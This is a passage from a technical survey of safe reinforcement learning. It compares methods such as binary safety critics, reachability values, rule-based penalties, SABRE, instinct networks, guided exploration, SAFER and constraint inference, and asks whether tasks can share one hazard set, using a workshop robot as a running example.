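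*Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a critic of this kind and then restricts the agent to actions with a low estimated risk, including when the agent later learns new tasks. On simulated control problems, its agents failed substantially less often while learning than agents trained with earlier methods, and on one task they also performed better. The paper does not resolve how to handle states and actions unlike any in the critic's training data, where a low risk estimate may be unreliable.

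### Why can the recursion have several solutions?

Replace the shelf at position 5 with a wall, so that the episode goes on forever, and suppose that every move works as intended. Instead of the risk under a clumsy policy, one can ask whether the best possible policy could avoid a violation. Castellano and colleagues write the answer as a function $b$ that is 0 if it could and 1 if it could not:

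$$b(s,a) = h(s) + \big(1 - h(s)\big)\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

They call this the *binary Bellman equation*. In the corridor, the correct solution is 1 for both actions at position 1 and for moving left at position 2, and 0 for everything else. But a function that is 1 everywhere also satisfies the equation. Outside the hazard, the equation only requires each action's value to equal the lowest value at the next position, which is true when every value is 1, so positions 3 and 4 can each count as unsafe because the other does.

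A one-way door adds a third solution. Suppose the robot can go from position 4 to position 3, but stays at 3 if it tries to go back. The new solution marks positions 4 and 5 as safe and positions 2 and 3 as unsafe, even though a robot at position 3 could push against the closed door forever without harm.

Castellano and colleagues prove that these errors are always on the cautious side. Every solution except the one that is 1 everywhere marks out a region where the agent can stay forever without a violation. The agent also cannot enter this region from outside, which is all they mean by calling it maximal. The region with positions 4 and 5 is maximal in this sense but leaves out two safe positions.

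The usual remedy is to multiply the minimum by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Each round of updates then shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions by at least that factor, so only one solution can exist. Such an update rule is called a *contraction*. For a robot that keeps pushing right at the wall in position 5, the value must equal $\gamma$ times itself, so it must be 0.

However, the discount makes distant dangers look smaller. A doomed state $n$ steps from its violation gets a value of $\gamma^n$ instead of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of 0.5, the agent would accept a doomed state 69 steps before the violation. The designer can lower the threshold, but the agent then rejects more actions that are safe.

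Castellano and colleagues keep the undiscounted equation and use data to rule out the false solution. They train a neural network to classify state-action pairs as safe or unsafe, starting from a few pairs known to be safe. The agent then picks at random among the actions that the network classifies as safe. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm uses the equation to label the new transitions and retrains the network until it reproduces every label. It repeats these two steps until the labels stop changing. In the corridor, a known safe action at position 5 would rule out the solution that is 1 everywhere. With the one-way door, the designer would also need a known safe action at position 2 or 3, so the choice of examples affects how much of the safe region the agent finds.

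This approach assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, $b$ is 1 whenever even the best policy has any chance of a violation. For the workshop robot with wheels that slip once in 100 deliveries, the long route would count as no safer than the short one. A violation budget of zero has the same problem.

### Signed distance and the unified operator

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, uses a graded signal instead of a binary one. The *signed distance* to the hazard set is positive outside the set and negative inside it. The value of a state is the smallest signed distance the agent will reach from there if it acts as well as possible. If the moving workshop robot can stop half a metre short of the zone, the value is 0.5. If it will overshoot the boundary by 20 centimetres even with full braking, the value is −0.2. A negative value means the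 agent can no longer avoid the hazard, while a positive value is the distance it can still keep from it.

According to *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the exact calculations scale poorly and typically require knowledge of how the system moves. Ma and colleagues instead learn a model of the system, place calibrated error margins around its predictions, and check whether the system stays safe within these margins for a chosen number of steps. An agent can also learn the values by trial and error, usually with a discount.

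Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, take this option and learn safety and reward together. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative in the hazard set and at least 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the disturbances that their method also handles, the safety value of a fixed policy is

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\big\{g(s),\; \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')]\big\}.$$

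When $\gamma$ is close to 1, this is close to the smallest margin on the path ahead. The agent picks its actions by a joint value that also includes the reward $r$:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g(s)\} + \gamma \min\big\{r + \mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')],\; Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big\}.$$

Because of the last minimum, if an action leads to a clearly negative safety value, no amount of later reward can raise its joint value above roughly that level. In a penalised sum, by contrast, a large enough reward can offset any violation.

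Because of the discount, the first equation has a single solution for any fixed policy, and the second has a single solution for any fixed safety value. But the policy depends on $Q$, the safety value depends on the policy, and $Q$ depends on the safety value, so learning all three together might not converge. Rao and colleagues update the safety value faster than the joint value, and prove that for finite problems this method converges to the best safe policy under certain conditions.

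The designer has to multiply the margin by a large enough number, since otherwise the cap also cuts off reward in safe states. If rewards are at most 1 per step, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the smallest safety value that a safe policy can have is 0.1, a factor of 1,010 is enough. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that large factors can make the calculations unstable and that in practice the designer has to tune the factor.

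Across 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot, a neural-network version of the method had a highest average cost of 0.03 per episode. A Lagrangian version of PPO earned a higher return on one walking task (3,963 against 2,870) but had an average cost of 0.25. These are strong results, though the proof does not cover neural networks. The method also assumes that someone has supplied a continuous margin, so it does not solve the problem for an agent that sees only 0 or 1.

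A graded signal does not guarantee better learning. Castellano and colleagues compared their binary critic with one that learned from signed distance, on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The binary critic led to far fewer failures during training. Its final policy was almost always safe, while the signed-distance critic was fully safe only at strict thresholds that left the agent fewer actions to choose from. The test used one simple system and five seeds, and the binary critic started with known safe examples. Still, the discount and the threshold seem to have hurt the signed-distance critic more than the extra information helped it.

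### Rules and step counts

Designers often know something about danger that they cannot express as a distance. Marchesini and colleagues write such knowledge as rules for a wheeled robot that navigates by laser, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". "Close" means within the distance the robot needs to turn away at full speed. When the robot is in a state that a rule covers, the algorithm samples other states covered by that rule and checks which action the current policy would pick in each. The penalty is the share of samples in which the policy would break the rule. They call this the violation metric, although it measures likely decisions rather than time spent in the hazard set.

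The robot can therefore learn about 100 nearby situations from one visit without entering any of them. With 100 samples, the estimate was within 1 per cent of the value from formal verification, which checks every state a rule covers. The estimate took about 0.05 seconds, while verification took more than two and a half minutes. The table shows results from a simulated environment that the robots had not seen before, where they could pass through obstacles but received a penalty for doing so.

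| Training method | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO with an indicator penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO with the rule-based penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The rule-based penalty was better than the indicator on both measures. Formal verification of the trained policies gave weaker evidence. The robots trained with rules broke them least often overall, but the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

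In the experiments, robots often collided in situations that none of the designers' handwritten rules covered. Marchesini and colleagues therefore automatically generated a new rule after each collision, barring the robot from repeating its last action in similar states. On a drone task with no handwritten rules, these automatic rules alone outperformed the indicator penalty. But each rule forbids only one action, even if several would have caused a crash.

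Mani and colleagues turn the binary indicator into a graded signal. After each episode, their algorithm labels every state with the number of steps until the next violation. On the workshop robot's short route, the first four states get the labels 4, 3, 2 and 1. If an episode has no violations, every state gets the highest label, which means "no violation within the model's horizon". A neural network learns to predict the distribution of these labels for each state, and the agent receives the prediction as an extra input. For the starting point, which both routes share, the network would predict a mixture of 4 and the highest label.

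They added this input to several existing algorithms. With CPO, the average return on a Safety Gym navigation task rose from 6.25 to 11.63, but violations fell only from about 16 to 15 per 1,000 training steps. The limit was 10 violations per episode. In a task where a robot hand must turn a pen without dropping it, the return rose from 4,154 to 7,176, and drops during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797. Adding a single number for the chance of a violation under the current policy did not help CPO, which already learns to estimate future costs.

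The number of steps to a hazard does not measure whether the agent can still escape. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in a hazard. An agent at the start of the track cannot avoid the hazard, but the model gives its state a low risk because the hazard is many steps away. The binary Bellman equation without a discount would give that state a value of 1.

### How a wrong gradient misleads

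A graded cost can also make the agent less safe than the plain indicator would. Suppose the workshop's designer wants to warn the robot early and sets a cost of 1 for each step inside the zone and 0.5 for each step right next to it. The long route runs beside the zone for six steps, so its cost is 3. The short route has three steps inside the zone and two right next to it, so its cost is 4. With a penalty weight of 2, the long route is worth $6 - 2 \times 3 = 0$ points and the short route $10 - 2 \times 4 = 2$, so the robot drives through the zone. With the plain indicator and the same weight, the long route would be worth 6 points and the short route 4, so the robot would stay out of the zone.

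The designer could avoid this by making the penalty for being close smaller, or by giving the robot its distance to the zone as an input and leaving the penalty unchanged. Mani and colleagues take the second approach. A wrong estimate can still slow the agent's learning or lead it into a violation, but it does not change what counts as a violation. Marchesini and colleagues replace the penalty, so the quality of the final policy depends more directly on their rules. Replacing the penalty seems worth the risk where the designer can measure the danger well, as with braking distance. The indicator is a better target when nobody is sure what makes a situation dangerous, because a person only has to judge whether a state is acceptable, not how bad it is.

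### What can be proved from binary labels?

An agent can avoid violations during training if someone can tell it whether actions it has not yet taken are safe. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) study an agent that can ask a labeller between episodes whether an action would be safe in a state the agent has already visited. Each label applies to one state-action pair and is always correct. A person could instead label whole runs, but those labels would not identify which action caused the violation.

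Suppose the workshop robot is at spot 40 in an aisle and knows that moves beyond some spot are unsafe, but not which spot. It asks the labeller whether moving to spot 41 would be safe. If the labeller says yes, the robot can go there in the next episode and ask about spot 42. If the labeller eventually says that moving from spot 63 to spot 64 is unsafe, the robot has found the boundary without crossing it.

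SABRE, the algorithm Bennett and colleagues propose, keeps a list of all the safety rules that agree with the labels so far and uses only policies that are safe under every one of them. It first ignores the task's reward and instead rewards the agent for reaching states where the remaining rules disagree. It then obtains labels for those states, removes the rules that the labels contradict, and repeats these steps. Finally, it searches for the policy with the highest return among those that are safe under all the remaining rules.

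The proof requires the correct rule to be on the initial list and the agent to know at least one policy that never takes an unsafe action, such as standing still. The agent's path therefore can't include a state with no safe action. A robot with too much momentum to stop before the zone would be in such a state, so the labeller has to mark the earlier acceleration as unsafe. Bennett and colleagues also assume a learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward while using only permitted policies, and they put two technical limits on the complexity of the environment and the rules.

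Under these assumptions, SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With high probability, the final policy's return is also close to that of the best safe policy. Making the remaining gap ten times smaller raises the bound on the number of episodes at least tenfold, but raises the bound on the number of labels only slightly. The bounds are loose. For one standard algorithm on problems with finitely many states, the bound on episodes grows with the eighth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 256.

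Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial problem with four actions and five steps per episode. Over 7,000 episodes, it took no unsafe actions and queried labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. Its final return was similar to that of PPO, which took many unsafe actions during training. SABRE also used PPO as its learning algorithm in this test, although PPO lacks the guarantee that the proof requires.

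Bennett and colleagues also explain what the agent loses by getting only yes-or-no answers. If it knows that the safety margin changes linearly with position, and it measures a margin of 3 at one spot and 1 at another two metres closer to the hazard, it can work out that the boundary is one metre further on. If it gets only a "safe" label at each spot, it learns that the boundary lies somewhere beyond the second one, and it has to keep asking as it approaches. Bennett and colleagues chose yes-or-no answers because people find them easier to give. They regard it as a major limitation that the correct rule must be on the list. If it is missing, SABRE can become certain that an unsafe action is safe.

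## What is gained by assuming that all tasks share one hazard set?

In the earlier example, the workshop robot committed 600 training violations while it learned to deliver to one shelf. Suppose it has to learn to deliver to nine more shelves, each with a similar shortcut. If it starts from scratch every time, it commits a total of about 6,000 violations. The zone is the same for all ten shelves, so if the robot can keep what it has learned about the zone and relearn only the route, the total stays near 600. If it also does its first learning in a simulator, the people at the machine may be exposed to hardly any violations.

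Grbic and Risi assume a shared hazard set in both of their papers. This assumption fits the conjecture by Ray and colleagues that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do. Several experiments have since tested it, though they differ in what they keep the same.

### What does "the same hazard set" mean?

The zone in the workshop could be the same across tasks in at least three ways. It could cover the same coordinates on the same floor. It could produce the same sensor pattern, for example because red tape marks its edge and the robot's camera detects the tape wherever it is. Or it could follow from the same verbal rule, such as "keep away from people at work", however the people mark the area.

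If the owner moves the machine across the room, the coordinates change but the tape looks the same. If the owner sends the robot to a second workshop, where yellow posts mark the danger, the rule still applies but the robot's experience with red tape does not help.

Defining $h$ as a function of the state does not distinguish between these cases. If the state describes everything in the room, one function can cover every possible layout, and all tasks share a hazard set almost by definition. The agent may still never have encountered most of that set. A list of forbidden coordinates is easy to learn but useless on a new floor. A rule about people applies everywhere, but to follow it the agent must recognise people in unfamiliar surroundings.

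### An instinct evolved on one map

Meta-Learned Instinctual Networks (MLIN), a 2020 system by Grbic and Risi, has two neural networks. The policy network learns the current task. The instinct network stays fixed during this learning and can weaken or redirect the policy network's moves. The agent starts in the middle of a small map with four no-go areas and has to reach one of four goals. It observes its own position and its distance from the no-go areas, but not the goal's position, which it must infer from rewards alone.

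Training uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent explores for 2,000 steps with one goal, updates its policy network, and then makes a final run without random exploration. Its score is the reward from the final run minus a penalty for every violation while exploring. The policy network then returns to its initial weights, and the agent starts on the next goal.

The outer loop is an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 480 agents, each with its own initial policy weights, instinct weights and learning rate. After every agent has tried all four goals, slightly altered copies of the best tenth form the next generation. Only the outer loop changes the instinct. Because violations during exploration lower the score, evolution favours agents that are safe while they learn, not just afterwards. In an example run, the agents first evolved to avoid the no-go areas and only later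 to reach the goals.

In the final test, each agent explored and then updated its policy network once. The goal score in the table is the negative sum of the agent's distances from the goal, so values closer to 0 are better. Each goal is about 0.64 units from the start and a run lasts at most 20 steps, so an agent that never moved would score about −12.7.

| Agent | Goal score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
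| MLIN | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| MLIN with the instinct switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| MLIN's instinct with an untrained policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |

The agents that evolved without an instinct had the fewest violations. But their average goal score was only slightly better than an agent would get by staying put, and it varied widely (standard deviation 10.4). Grbic and Risi conclude that these agents could not consistently reach the goals without entering the no-go areas. The plain learner's goal score is not very informative, because a single update from random weights is hardly enough to learn anything. Its 75.9 violations are a better guide to what an unprepared agent does while it explores.

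The last two rows matter most for the idea of learning avoidance once and reusing it. The evolved policy network still committed only 8.6 violations with the instinct switched off, so a good part of the avoidance was in its initial weights. Pairing the instinct with an untrained policy cut violations by more than half compared with plain learning, but the resulting 33.4 is still far above 0.05. The two networks had evolved together, and neither kept the agent safe alone. An engineer who attached this instinct to another learner should therefore expect much weaker protection than in the first row.

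The test also used the same no-go areas and the same four goals as the evolutionary training. The agent had to learn each goal afresh, but its ancestors had explored the same map for many generations. Since the agent knew its own coordinates, its instinct could have encoded where the no-go areas were. The experiment therefore supports the shared-set assumption only for hazards that stay in the same places. The table leaves out violations during evolution, when the population explored for 3.84 million steps per generation.

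### An instinct that works on new layouts

Evolution of this kind takes a great deal of computing, so Grbic and Risi replaced it in 2021 with a cheaper procedure, instinct-regulated reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy network proposes an action $a_P$, which includes random noise for exploration. The instinct network receives the sensor readings and also this proposed action. It outputs an action of its own, $a_I$, and a number $m$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the proposal gets through. The robot then carries out

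$$a = m\,a_P + (1 - m)\,a_I.$$

Suppose the policy network proposes driving forward at 0.1 towards a hazard, and the instinct outputs $m = 0.2$ and a reverse speed of 0.05. The result is $0.2 \times 0.1 - 0.8 \times 0.05 = -0.02$, so the robot backs away slightly. With $m = 1$, the instinct would not interfere. The new instinct receives the proposed action as input because it has to work with an unfamiliar policy network. The 2020 instinct did not receive it, because it had evolved alongside one policy network and could rely on that network's behavior.

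Pre-training has two phases. Grbic and Risi first train a policy network to drive to a goal on a floor without hazards. They then add 24 hazards, freeze the policy network and train an instinct to work with it. Because the policy network ignores hazards, it keeps driving into them, which gives the instinct plenty to learn from. After pre-training, they replace the policy network with an untrained one, which learns a new task where mistakes matter with the trained instinct attached.

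The new tasks were versions of Buttons and Push from Safety Gym. In Buttons, eight hazards appeared at random positions in each episode. In Push, 20 hazards formed a grid between the robot and the box it had to move. Remembering where hazards had been would have been useless in Buttons, but hazards looked the same to the robot's sensors in every task. The robot had a ring of 16 range sensors that responded only to hazards, and separate sets for the other kinds of object. Because the simulator identified the hazards in this way, the instinct only had to learn how to steer around them.

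Under these conditions the instinct transferred well. While learning Buttons, the protected agent committed a median of 608 violations per run across ten training runs. Each run had 300 rounds of 215 episodes, so this is about one violation per 106 episodes. Grbic and Risi cite 25 violations per episode for constrained algorithms on Safety Gym's own Buttons tasks, but those algorithms were trained only to stay within a budget of 25, and the environments differ.

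A better comparison is with an agent whose single network learned the Goal task and then the new one. It committed fewer violations than an agent that started from scratch, so its experience with hazards carried over. But it still committed substantially more than the agent with the instinct, because nothing stopped it when it tried random actions. In Push, the instinct prevented nearly all violations, whereas the other agents had large spikes in violations.

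The protection reduced reward somewhat in Buttons, where the agent with the instinct moved more slowly and sometimes stopped when hazards blocked its path. In Push, its median reward was similar to that of the other agents. These counts exclude the pre-training.

### What does the instinct earn its reward for?

An instinct that stopped the robot altogether would prevent every violation, so its reward has to discourage needless interference. The published formula is

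$$r_I = \big(1 - h(s)\,H_I\big)\; m\; r\; D.$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for the step, which is positive when the robot gets closer to its goal and negative when it moves away. Grbic and Risi set $H_I$, which controls the punishment for a violation, to 100 and the scaling factor $D$ to 15. Outside the hazards, the instinct gets the most reward by leaving $m$ at 1 while the policy network drives the robot to the goal. Inside a hazard, the first factor becomes −99, so progress toward the goal gives a large negative reward.

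The formula as printed has some odd consequences because it multiplies its terms. The table gives the instinct's reward for a step that changes the distance to the goal by 0.01.

| Situation | Robot approaches the goal | Robot moves away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the hazards, $m = 0.5$ | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| Inside a hazard, $m = 0.5$ | −7.425 | 7.425 |
| Inside a hazard, $m = 0$ | 0 | 0 |

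If the robot moves away from its goal inside a hazard, two minus signs cancel, so the instinct receives a large positive reward. If the instinct has taken full control, its reward is 0 wherever the robot is, so it is not penalized for a violation that it alone caused.

The factor $m$ does not prevent the instinct from exploiting this, even though the instinct can only reverse the robot by lowering $m$. Suppose the policy network drives towards the goal at full speed and the instinct reverses at full speed. The robot then moves at $2m - 1$ times full speed, and inside a hazard the printed reward is highest at $m = 0.25$, where a step backwards gives the instinct about 12 times the reward of an unhindered step towards the goal on safe ground.

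The trained instinct avoided hazards, so it evidently did not learn to do this. One possible reason is that a policy network that always heads for the goal commits most of its violations while approaching it, and the formula penalizes those violations correctly. Another is that Grbic and Risi's released code calculates the reward differently. Anyone reusing the idea could instead subtract the penalty, as in $r_I = m\,r\,D - h(s)\,H_I$, so that every violation is penalized equally, whatever the direction of travel and whichever network is in control.

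### One hazard set, two penalty weights

During transfer, the new policy network also received a penalty for each violation. Grbic and Risi looked for the penalty weights at which the agents without an instinct learned best, found 1 for Buttons and 10 for Push, and used the same weights for the agent with the instinct. The suitable weight therefore differed by a factor of ten, even though the two tasks shared a hazard indicator.

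This is expected from the two-route example, where the necessary weight depended on how much reward the robot gained per violation. A designer who reuses a hazard set but relies on a fixed penalty therefore has to retune the weight for each task. Tuning requires training several agents, each of which commits violations along the way, and this reduces the savings expected from sharing the set. With a violation budget, the designer can keep the same budget for all tasks and let the algorithm find a separate penalty weight for each.

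### Is a shared hazard set enough?

*Learning to be Safe* also separates a stage where failures are tolerable from one where they are not, but it transfers its safety critic instead of a second policy. In the new task, the critic again restricts the agent to low-risk actions, and if no sampled action qualifies, the agent takes the least risky one. The same indicator marks failures in both stages. A four-legged robot fails if it falls, and a robot hand that turns a cube fails if it drops the cube, regardless of where the robot is in a room.

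The four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. While learning the faster speed, it fell around 5 per cent of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a navigation problem with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent with the critic had a fall rate of 1 per cent. The robot hand learned to turn a cube 90 degrees and then had to turn it 135 degrees. With the critic, it dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but it performed worse than a hand trained without the critic, because the critic made it too cautious about the larger turn.

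The hand's failure set was the same in both tasks, but the estimate of which actions were dangerous fitted the second task less well. Risk depends on the hazard set, how the robot moves and what it will do next. If the workshop owner polishes the floor, the zone does not move, but the robot has to brake earlier. *Learning to be Safe* includes a test in which the four-legged robot moved to a floor with 25 per cent more friction.

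The critic's short horizon may have helped it transfer. Its default discount factor is 0.7 and its default risk threshold is 0.1, so the agent rejects an action that is certain to end in failure six steps later but accepts one that is certain to end in failure seven steps later. This gives little warning, but what happens to a walking robot in the next six steps probably depends more on its balance than on its task, so the critic's estimates are less likely to become outdated when the task changes.

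*Learning to be Safe* proves that the agent's risk stays below the threshold throughout the new task if several assumptions hold, including that pre-training has covered all the states and actions the agent will meet later. A robot that has only walked slowly may not have visited the states it passes through when it speeds up, so the guarantee might not apply to it even though falling counts as a violation in both tasks. The experiments do not rely on these assumptions.

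### When does a safe policy stay safe?

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition under which a policy that is safe in one task is guaranteed to be safe in another. The new task usually has details that the old one lacked, such as the position of a goal, and a function removes these details from each state. The condition is that if two states are the same after this removal, every action has the same expected future cost in both. If the tasks also have the same actions, and the new task's violation budget is at least as high as the old one's, then every policy that stays within the budget in the old task also does so in the new one.

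Yang and colleagues require equal costs under every possible policy, which is stricter than their result needs. A policy that uses the destination could send the robot through the zone on the way to one shelf and around it on the way to another, so the costs would differ. A policy carried over from the old task can't do this because it does not receive the destination. For such a policy, it is enough that the removed details affect neither how the robot moves nor what counts as a violation. The shelf number meets this condition, but the weight of the part on board does not if a heavy load lengthens the braking distance, even though the zone is the same for all loads.

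The theorem's guarantee covers only the old policy, which was not trained for the new goal, so another policy must still learn the new task. Yang and colleagues therefore train two policies. The *guide* learns in a controlled setting without task reward. It receives the violation signal, and a bonus for moving keeps it from staying still. The *student* then learns the new task, partly by imitating the guide, which it does more closely when the student's own behaviour is unsafe. In the more successful version, the student controls the robot at the start of each episode, and the guide takes over after the first violation until the episode ends.

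They tested this on three navigation problems in Safety Gym, with ten seeds each. Only their method and one other stayed within the budget throughout training, and the other had help from an expert policy that had already learned the target task. When they gradually handed control from the guide to the student without the switch after a violation, the agent exceeded the budget in the two harder problems.

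Pre-training on the same hazards did not make CPO or a Lagrangian algorithm safer, and Yang and colleagues infer that the pre-trained policies adapted poorly to the new reward. Grbic and Risi obtained a more favourable result for ordinary pre-training, but both studies found that an agent learns a new task more safely if it keeps a fixed, cautious policy alongside the one being trained. Further training can overwrite what the agent learned about the hazards during pre-training.

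The switch works only because the budget is above zero. The guide steps in only after the student has committed a violation, which would be too late if the hazard were a person. Yang and colleagues also leave the guide's training out of their results. They argue that it matters less as more tasks reuse the same guide, which is the reasoning behind the 600 violations shared among ten shelves. They acknowledge that the guide may be useless if the cost function changes.

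### One rule for many containers

In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) tested tasks that share something closer to a rule stated in words. A simulated robot arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the container, as in the board game *Operation*. The rule is the same in all 40 tasks, but the containers and objects differ in shape and size. The arm receives only small camera images, with no sensor reading for the position of the container's edge.

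The method learns from a large collection of recorded movements in which each step is labeled as breaking the rule or not. A neural network uses the most recent images to infer a summary of what is dangerous in the current scene. A second network uses this summary to make safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely. When the arm learns a new task, it chooses among the actions that this second network offers. It learns from success and failure at the task but receives no violation signal, so its information about the rule comes only from the recordings.

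Slack and colleagues evaluated the method on six of the more complex tasks, training for 50,000 steps on each. They compared it with SAC, a standard algorithm that learned from scratch, and with PARROT, which also learns useful actions from recordings but does not use unsafe examples. Each cell gives the number of violations during training, followed by the success rate.

| Task | Learning from scratch (SAC) | PARROT | SAFER |
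|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 / 0% | 6,332 / 0% | 610 / 21% |
| 2 | 876 / 0% | 307 / 13% | 51 / 87% |
| 3 | 1,055 / 0% | 13 / 26% | 10 / 89% |
| 4 | 2,736 / 0% | 541 / 16% | 455 / 28% |
| 5 | 2,188 / 0% | 2,414 / 34% | 1,707 / 54% |
| 6 | 756 / 2% | 932 / 6% | 7 / 83% |

SAFER had the fewest violations and the highest success rate on every task, so in these tests its greater safety did not reduce success. Compared with learning from scratch, it reduced violations by 99 per cent on task 6 but by only 22 per cent on task 5, where violations still occurred in more than 3 per cent of all steps. The rule was the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from how well the networks recognised it in the images or how hard it was to obey.

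On task 1, PARROT committed three times as many violations as the agent that started from scratch. Slack and colleagues explain that a network trained only on good examples can assign a high probability to unsafe actions because its training data contained none. Experience from other tasks can therefore make an agent more dangerous if that experience includes no mistakes. The recordings for SAFER came from the same family of 40 tasks as the evaluation, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform on containers of an entirely different kind.

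### Inferring the hazard set from several tasks

In all these experiments, someone had already labelled the violations. A shared hazard set can also help when nobody has specified the hazards but the robot can watch someone who knows them. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of inferring a constraint that several tasks share. For example, a self-driving car must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. The paper's method generates trajectories assumed to be unsafe and searches for an unsafe set consistent with both these and the safe demonstrations.

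Suppose an experienced operator steers the workshop robot by remote control and always takes the long route to the shelf. The robot knows the reward, so it can work out that the short route would have earned 4 points more. If the operator is competent, something on the short route must be off limits. But the robot can't tell from one task which of the ten spots along the route are off limits, and it could be all of them.

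Other tasks narrow this down. If the operator also delivers to a cupboard near the start and crosses the first four spots on the way, those four are safe. If a delivery from a bench crosses the last three, they are safe too. That leaves the three spots in the middle, where the zone is. The robot still can't tell whether all three are hazardous or only one, because a single forbidden spot would make the operator go round.

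Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) turn this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They start from a weakness of earlier single-task methods. A learner that explores a little of everything will visit every state it can reach, and the easiest way to explain why the expert didn't visit them all is to forbid every state the expert never visited. In the workshop, the robot would conclude that only the long route is allowed, so it could never deliver to a different shelf.

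With $K$ tasks, the algorithm looks for one cost function $c$ that fits all of them:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K \ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_{r_k - \lambda_k c}(\pi_k^E) - J_{r_k - \lambda_k c}(\pi_k)\Big],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward in task $k$, $\pi_k^E$ the expert's policy, $\pi_k$ the learner's policy, and $J$ the expected sum of the quantity in its subscript. For a candidate cost function, the algorithm trains one learner per task to earn as much as possible within the constraint. If the learners do things that the experts avoid, it picks a new cost function that penalises those things, and repeats. It considers only cost functions under which all the experts count as safe.

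Each task has its own multiplier $\lambda_k$, so the penalty for violating the shared constraint can differ between tasks. This would accommodate a case like Buttons and Push, where the best penalty weights were 1 and 10. Kim and colleagues say this separate scaling is why an impossibility result by Lindner and others does not apply to their method. Lindner's approach treats all undemonstrated behaviour as unsafe and lets the agent only mix demonstrated runs. It doesn't require knowledge of the expert's reward, but the agent may do very badly on a new task.

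For a single demonstrated task, Kim and colleagues prove that a learner trained on the inferred constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and, after enough rounds, exceeds the expert's true cost by an arbitrarily small amount. This result does not guarantee that the inferred constraint will be right for a new reward, which may draw the agent to states that no expert visited or had a reason to avoid.

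Recovering the true constraint exactly takes far more evidence. Kim and colleagues describe each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state. The constraint divides the space of such lists into a safe and an unsafe part with a flat boundary, and experts who use up their whole budget lie on that boundary. Just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane, it takes $n$ experts to determine the boundary for lists with $n$ entries, and none of them can behave like a mixture of the others. A floor with 100 positions and four moves would require 400 such experts.

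The result also requires each expert to have some chance of reaching every reachable state. An operator who never enters the zone fails this requirement, so exact recovery is possible only with experts who sometimes commit violations, within a positive budget. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim for policies that are as safe as the expert's. In simulations, they recovered the true constraint on some tasks after restricting the form it could take. They also report that using several tasks let them identify constraints that would have been hard to learn from one.

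The method depends on the shared-set assumption more than an instinct or a guide does, because it uses every demonstration as evidence about every task. If the operator once drives into the zone to bring a spare part to the machine, the algorithm discards every cost function under which that trip was unsafe. It may then treat the zone as safe for all other deliveries.

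## When does the hazard set depend on the task, and what can be done?

Safety Gym's Button task breaks the assumption of a shared hazard set. Pressing any button but the lit one is a violation, and after each correct press the environment lights a new button and leaves everything else in place. The same button can therefore be the robot's goal at one moment and a violation later in the same episode. Ray and colleagues list this among the challenges of their environments, since a robot can mistake a wrong button for a goal. Grbic and Risi avoided the problem when they tested their instinct networks on this task, because they counted only the circular hazards as violations.

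There is a simple formal repair. Let $z$ stand for the task, here the number of the lit button, and let $S_h^z$ be the hazard set in task $z$. If the designer adds $z$ to the state, the set

$$\hat{S}_h = \{(s, z) : s \in S_h^z\}$$

is the same for every task. The hazard indicator now depends on the pair $(s,z)$, and the definitions of violations, budgets and penalty weights apply as before.

Adding the task to the state always gives a fixed hazard set, even if a designer chooses a different set for each task at random. A fixed extended set therefore does not show that the tasks share hazards. Suppose a floor has 100 positions and the robot has ten tasks, so the extended set classifies 1,000 pairs. Learning the labels for nine tasks gives the robot no information about the remaining 100 pairs unless something connects the tenth task to the first nine. The assumption that tasks share a hazard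 set is informative only if the state description leaves out the task. It then means that $h_z(s) = h(s)$ for every task $z$, so the indicator depends only on the state.

Including the task in the state makes the hazard set fixed, but how the task is represented affects whether the robot can apply what it has learned to a new task. If the robot receives only a code for the lit button, it cannot infer what code 4 means from its experience with codes 1 to 3. If it can see which button is lit, the single rule "do not touch an unlit button" covers every button, including new ones.

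### Two errors in a kitchen

A kitchen robot has learned to carry plates and wipe the worktop. In both tasks, reaching over the hot hob counts as a violation. Its owner now asks it to stir the soup, which it can do only by reaching over the hob. For this task the old hazard set is *over-inclusive*, because it contains states that the robot legitimately needs to enter.

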